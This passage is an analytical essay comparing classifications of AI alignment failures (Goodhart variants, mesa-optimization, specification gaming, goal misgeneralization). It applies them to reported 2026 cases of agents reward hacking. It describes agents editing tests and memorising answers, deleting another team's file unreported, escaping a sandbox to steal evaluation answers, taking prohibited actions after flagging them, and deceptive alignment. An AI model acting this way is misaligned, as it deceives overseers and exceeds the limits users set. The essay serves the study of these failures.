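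| Deceptive | A model serves the base objective only as a means to another goal | It stops when this no longer helps that goal | Adversarial |

The instrumental pairing is exact. Cleaning the floor puts dust in the vacuum cleaner, and so does emptying the plant pot, which gives the same structure as tampering:

clean floor → dust in the cleaner ← soil from the pot

Side-effect alignment is harder to place. Scattering dust is an intervention, so one could call the failure causal. Still, the robot that sweeps the same dust over and over closely resembles the boat that hits the same blocks over and over, and Krakovna and Kumar are at least consistent in calling both extremal. (Despite its name, side-effect alignment has little to do with the broken vase. The name means that the robot serves the base objective as a by-product.)

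Approximate alignment raises the same problem as the first gap. When a network cannot represent the base objective exactly, its error may be systematic rather than random, just as it may be when a designer's formalism cannot express what the designer wants.

The deceptive pairing fits the idea of an agent that knows how it will be selected and acts on that knowledge beforehand, but it changes what the symbols mean. In the other three rows, the proxy U is the mesa-objective. In the deceptive row, the proxy is the training score, which the model exploits, and the mesa-objective is the adversary's separate goal.

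The list of four is also Krakovna and Kumar's own selection. Hubinger and colleagues' basic classification has three kinds: proxy alignment (which includes the side-effect and instrumental kinds), approximate alignment, and suboptimality alignment. They treat deceptive alignment separately. Krakovna and Kumar leave out suboptimality alignment, in which a model behaves well only because of some defect in its reasoning. One example is a robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of matter in existence, and which cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. When it learns that this is false, it stops cleaning. No Goodhart effect is an obvious match, because the failure comes from better knowledge and needs neither an extreme proxy value nor an intervention. In another example, a model knows only a simple, harmless strategy until it has run long enough to find a complicated,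 harmful one, which looks like extremal Goodhart. The four pairings are useful analogies, but they don't show that the two lists have the same structure.

### Outer and inner alignment

In a comment, Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the mesa-optimization paper, welcomed the post and proposed a further correspondence. The paper divides alignment into an outer problem, the gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective, and an inner problem, the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger suggested that the outer problem matches the ideal–design gap and the inner problem matches the gap after it, but added that inner alignment is better called one part of that later gap because it concerns only mesa-optimizers.

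One of the post's authors agreed about inner alignment but not about outer alignment. The author replied that tampering lies in the later gap but is still an outer alignment problem, because it comes from a flaw in how someone implemented the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues' definitions give some support to each side. They define the base objective as whatever criterion the training process was using to choose between systems. If an agent has overwritten its reward function, that criterion is the new function, and the gap between it and the programmers' intentions is an outer problem. Elsewhere they describe outer alignment as matching the "specified loss function" (the score that training minimises) to the intended goal. If "specified" means what the designer stated, the specification was right and the outer problem had already been solved when the agent tampered with its reward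 function.

The first reading is neater. Under it, outer alignment covers everything from the ideal specification to the implementation specification, and inner alignment is part of what remains. The original three specifications don't allow this division, which is a point in favour of the level that Krakovna and Kumar added.

Alex Turner rejects the division between inner and outer alignment in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Turner argues that a loss function is a tool for shaping a network and need not express the goal the network should end up with. Attempts to write a grading rule that an AI cannot trick have failed for goals as different as making diamonds and moving strawberries onto plates. Turner takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in robust grading, not in the complexity of the goal.

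If Turner is right, a gap between the ideal and design specifications isn't necessarily a fault, since an imperfect reward might still train a model that behaves well. Goodhart effects arise from optimising a proxy, so the mapping's account of design problems still applies to agents that maximise their reward. It applies less to models that training has shaped without making them reward maximisers.

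### Is there a true objective to miss?

All of these disputes depend on the assumption that U* exists. Charlie Steiner questions it in "Reducing Goodhart", a sequence of forum posts that ends with *Goodhart: Endgame*. Steiner argues that people are physical systems, and that nobody can read a list of preferences off a brain. To infer what someone wants, an observer must choose a way of modelling that person, and several models may fit the facts equally well. Steiner calls the usual picture, in which a person has one set of true values that a proxy can miss, Absolute Goodhart. The alternative is Relative Goodhart, in which sets of inferred values can only be compared with each other.

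Suppose the household robot's owner complains about noise at night, which suggests a harm of 8 points, but also runs a loud washing machine at midnight, which suggests a harm of 3. The time saved by the noisy route is still worth 5. If the harm is 8, taking that route at night is worth −3 and the robot has failed. If the harm is 3, it is worth 2 and the robot has done well. If nothing about the owner settles which figure is right, the ideal specification is not fixed, so the mapping's first gap, which starts from that specification, has no single size.

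One can answer that assuming a true objective U* is generous, because if optimising a proxy goes wrong even when U* exists, the task is hardly safer without it. Steiner objects that the assumption also makes the task look hopeless, since an AI that learns human values would have to hit an almost infinitely small target. Steiner would instead have the AI aim for a region of acceptable interpretations and learn how people want to be modelled. Bad behaviour would then include interpreting people in ways they reject, or pushing the world into states where it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to them.

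Steiner grants that the usual picture works for easy cases, where people are wrong about what optimising a proxy will do. If a trainer rewards dolphins for each piece of litter they bring, and they learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces, nobody doubts that the trainer wanted a clean pool. Krakovna and Kumar's examples are of this kind. Any sensible model of the designer implies that the boat should finish the race, the vase stay whole and the agent deliver diamonds.

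Parts of the mapping can also hold without U*. An extremal effect then becomes a move into unfamiliar states, where reasonable models of a person's values disagree even though they agree in ordinary life. Steiner therefore still sees a use for methods that optimise mildly or avoid large side effects, since they keep the world close to familiar conditions. But these methods do little to let people choose how an AI interprets them. Steiner's objection therefore matters most for systems that must learn broad human values, where the ideal specification is in dispute.

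## Was the mapping taken up, and does it fit the failures of current AI systems?

Readers on LessWrong liked the post but seldom discussed it. In the forum's review of 2019 posts, one reviewer wrote that Krakovna and Kumar had done "a really good job of connecting different frameworks", and another reader praised the diagrams. According to *2019 Review*, the forum's announcement of the results, 88 people voted on 116 posts. The mapping draws on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which placed second, and *Selection vs Control*, which placed eleventh, but it was not in the top 15 itself.

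One of the post's two authors also reviewed it, still endorsing the mapping and recalling that the parts that were hard to match had usually been the concepts the author was most confused about. But the author had hoped for comments proposing other ways to match the two classifications, and took the lack of them as some evidence that connecting different maps of safety problems is less valuable than it had seemed.

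A lack of response to the mapping is weak evidence about whether it is right, since readers who agree may say nothing. Krakovna and Kumar's later work is more informative, because both kept writing about the same failures while at DeepMind.

### DeepMind's later categories

In April 2020 Krakovna, Kumar and colleagues published a post on specification gaming that drew on about 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over instead. This would also count as specification gaming under the 2019 mapping, because the designers chose a poor proxy. But the 2020 post also uses the term for a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator.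 The post also covers reward tampering, which had a separate gap in the 2019 mapping. One example is a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues included the bug because they thought the underlying problem was the designers' mistaken assumption about the simulator's physics, and that people who build real systems make similar assumptions, for instance that their software has no security holes.

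John Wentworth, commenting on LessWrong, doubted that this was a natural way to divide the problem, and asked why anything else would matter if a reward function faithfully captured what people want. Krakovna replied that one would still have to implement the function using correct assumptions about the environment and keep the agent from tampering with it. Linking to the 2019 post, Krakovna assigned capturing the task to the design specification and the other two problems to the implementation specification. So Krakovna was still using the added level in 2020, though the term "specification gaming" now covered both design and implementation problems.

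*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Krakovna and Kumar co-wrote, drops the added levels and returns to the original three specifications. It equates the ideal–design gap with specification gaming and outer misalignment, and the design–revealed gap with goal misgeneralization and inner misalignment. This is close to the correspondence that Evan Hubinger had proposed under the 2019 post. One of the post's authors had objected that his version left no good place for tampering, and the 2022 scheme doesn't solve that problem.

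The paper on goal misgeneralization adds detail to the one gap that the mapping did not match to a Goodhart effect. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system receives correct feedback in training but learns a goal that only happens to agree with it. In the paper's main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trains alongside an expert bot that does so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Both are robustness failures, but the first can do more harm because the agent competently pursues a wrong goal.

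Another of the paper's examples shows that Goodhart effects can arise in this gap too. An agent gets reward for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. It learns continuously, without resets. At first it is so clumsy that chopping faster always increases its reward. As it improves, it usually chops down every tree, and then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns restraint. The reward was correct throughout, so the mapping would put the failure between the implementation and revealed specifications. Yet its mechanism looks extremal, because the agent's own optimisation brought it to a state where chopping faster no longer increased its reward.

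#### A quiz with three answers

DeepMind's alignment team later taught a simpler scheme in a free online course, which includes a three-minute classification quiz by Krakovna (outline in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM alignment team*; quiz in Shah and Krakovna, *AGI safety course workbook*). Students decide whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. Competent behaviour is classed as specification gaming if the data was incorrect and as goal misgeneralization if it was correct. Incompetent behaviour with correct data is classed as capability misgeneralization.

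Applied to the quiz's four examples, these tests give the following answers, with the corresponding gap from 2019 in the last column.

| Failure | Incorrect training data? | Competent? | Quiz category | Gap in the 2019 mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game-playing agent lures an enemy off a cliff again and again for extra lives | Yes | Yes | Specification gaming | Model–design |
| A robot flips a Lego block instead of stacking it | Yes | Yes | Specification gaming | Model–design |
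| GPT-3 cannot repeat back an odd string of text | No | No | Capability misgeneralization | Implementation–revealed |
| InstructGPT explains how to break into a neighbour's house | Unclear | Yes | It depends | Either |

The classification in the last row depends heavily on facts about training. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model whose answers people rated for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses a similar answer it gave about shoplifting. If the raters seldom saw harmful requests, the model may have learned to be informative whatever the request. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from the model's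 answer alone, and the 2019 mapping has the same limitation.

#### The 2025 safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), to which Krakovna was a core contributor, sets out DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to features such as whether the user or the AI acts against the developer's intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say these four areas are not a categorization, because they overlap and leave some cases out. The areas are meant to group harms that similar measures could prevent, and Krakovna and Kumar had wanted the same from their classes.

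Shah and colleagues name two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Side effects no longer fall into a single category. If a system designs a new compound with destructive properties it could not have predicted, they call this a mistake, because the cause lies in the environment, not the system. If the harm comes from a flawed reward function, they count it as misalignment.

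They attribute their example of tampering to both sources. In that example, researchers trained language models in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

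Different schemes have treated tampering as a separate class, a kind of specification gaming, a mixture, or a kind of goal misgeneralization. Much of this disagreement arises because the schemes sort failures by different criteria. The 2019 mapping sorts them by what the agent exploits, and the 2025 categories by how training gave the agent a tendency to exploit it. Both can apply to the same failure, as when an agent overwrites its reward through a flaw in the code because earlier rewards taught it to look for such flaws.

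### Measuring over-optimisation

None of these categories show how much damage a proxy does. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured it. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step, so the researchers let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for U*. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its ratings and used these as the proxy U. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against U, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one that U rated highest. For the second method, the gain in U* followed the curve

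gain in U* = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original chatbot's (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best point is d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 the chatbot is no better than it was at the start, although its proxy score is higher than ever.

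The decline in U* after the peak supports the distinction between regressional and other effects, since independent, normally distributed noise alone never makes U* fall. Something else must cause the decline, such as an extremal or causal effect, but the curve doesn't show which. The curve does suggest that a developer could check U* occasionally and stop near the peak without knowing the cause. The classification matters less to developers who can do this.

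### A rival typology

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, set out a different scheme in 2025, based on a colleague's ideas. It starts from a chain in which someone's action affects the target, which affects the measurement:

action → U* → U

Anyone who knew everything about this chain and had unlimited time to compute could choose the best action, so a Goodhart failure must come from a mistaken belief about the chain. Such a belief can be wrong in three ways. An error of structure concerns which variables exist and which affect which. Drug developers who target the protein plaques found in Alzheimer's patients make this error if the plaques are only a symptom. An error of function concerns the shape of a relationship, as when people believed that a little alcohol was better for health than none. An error of randomness concerns chance, as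 when a planner assumes that very severe accidents are rarer than they are.

Each error can arise in three ways, which gives nine classes. The belief may have been wrong from the start, it may have become outdated, or the action itself may have disrupted a relationship that would otherwise have held.

The scheme clearly handles chance better than the 2019 mapping, because it has a category for mistakes about how heavy an error's tails are. But it also classifies the other variants differently. It treats extremal effects as errors of function and regressional effects as errors of structure, in which the action affects U through a second route that bypasses U*. Krakovna and Kumar draw almost the same diagram for tampering and call it causal, while Mateusz reserves "causal" for cases such as an action that has no influence on the target at all.

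The main drawback for an AI developer is that the scheme classifies the error of whoever holds the mistaken belief. An agent that rewrites its reward may understand the chain perfectly. In that case the mistake is its designer's, and the nine classes don't show at which stage of the work the designer made it. Mateusz leaves reward hacking and goal misgeneralization to future work.

### Reward hacking by language-model agents

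By 2026, language models were doing long tasks on their own, and "reward hacking" had become the usual name for an agent finding a way to score well without doing the job. In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Such large differences, even between models from one company, suggest that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating.

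Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The 2019 mapping separates the first two well. For example, a coding agent scored on the share of tests its program passes could tamper with the scorer by editing the test file so that every program passes, or undermine the goal by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

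Returning memorised answers exploits a poor proxy, so it belongs in the model–design gap and is extremal. The remedy is a better proxy, such as further tests that the agent never sees. Editing the file is tampering, a causal effect in the design–implementation gap, and the remedy is to lock the file or remove the agent's incentive to change it. Hidden tests are useless if the agent can rewrite the scorer, and locking the file doesn't stop the agent from memorising answers. In this case the labels work as Krakovna and Kumar hoped. A developer can't tell which remedy a model needs from a single cheating rate that adds the kinds together.

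Real cases fit the mapping less neatly. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this. If the proxy is the amount of space freed, it leaves out whether anyone needs the files, much as the robot's reward left out the vase. Under the mapping, this would count as a side effect, and the suggested remedy would be an impact measure. But the task required deleting files, so a general penalty for changing the surroundings would also discourage the deletions the user wanted. Classifying the failure as a side effect is correct in that a variable is missing, but the agent needs a more specific remedy, such as a rule to ask a file's owner before deleting it.

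#### Looking up the answers

A more serious case occurred in July 2026. A group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This is according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report from a Ukrainian news site. The evaluation's score, U, was supposed to reflect the agents' skill, U*. Stolen answers raise the score by another route, so the structure is the one that Krakovna and Kumar draw for tampering:

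skill → score ← stolen answers

The agents also had to exploit a flaw in the test environment, whose code is part of the implementation specification. The mapping fits so far, even though the agents did not need to tamper with the scorer.

Suppose instead that the answers had been on a public web page that the agents were free to read. The diagram would be the same, and the effect would still be causal. But the agents would have exploited no flaw in the code. The failure would lie in the design, because the evaluation's designers forgot that the page existed, and the mapping assigns only regressional and extremal effects to design failures. NIST, the American standards agency, puts both versions in one class, "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information that the evaluation's designers did not mean it to have. This class is at least as useful as the mapping's for choosing a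 remedy, since in both versions the evaluators need to keep the answers from the agents.

#### Which objective did the designer state?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own evaluations. It counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and none of its instructions encouraged this. A second language model read each attempt, including the tested model's reasoning, and flagged violations. Because this monitor could miss some, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

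The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in a hacking exercise and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

These cases are hard to place because a language-model agent has two design specifications, the instruction it receives for the task and the reward its developer used in training. Krakovna and Kumar's examples have only the reward. If we treat the instruction as the design specification, the designer stated the right objective, including the rules, and the model understood it but did something else. Unless the model exploited a flaw in the code, that is a gap between the implementation and revealed specifications, for which the mapping names no Goodhart effect. If we treat the training reward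 as the design specification, the same behaviour may be the familiar kind of specification gaming. If cheating often earned reward in training, the model may have learned to cheat whenever it can, and may keep doing so in a test that gives it no reward.

Some evidence supports the second account. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This resembles the progression from flattery to tampering that Shah and colleagues describe. The right remedy depends on which account applies. Clearer instructions will do little for a model that already understands the rules, but a developer who stops rewarding cheating in training might prevent both the cheating and the misbehaviour that follows. The most useful label therefore depends on the training process, which outside testers usually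 can't inspect.

Testers who see only behaviour need another way to sort what they find. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which had 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by how much it did to hide this, and 25 of the cases involve both. Anyone with a record of the agent's actions and reasoning can assign these scores, but they measure how serious an incident is, not what caused it, so they can't replace a classification like Krakovna and Kumar's.
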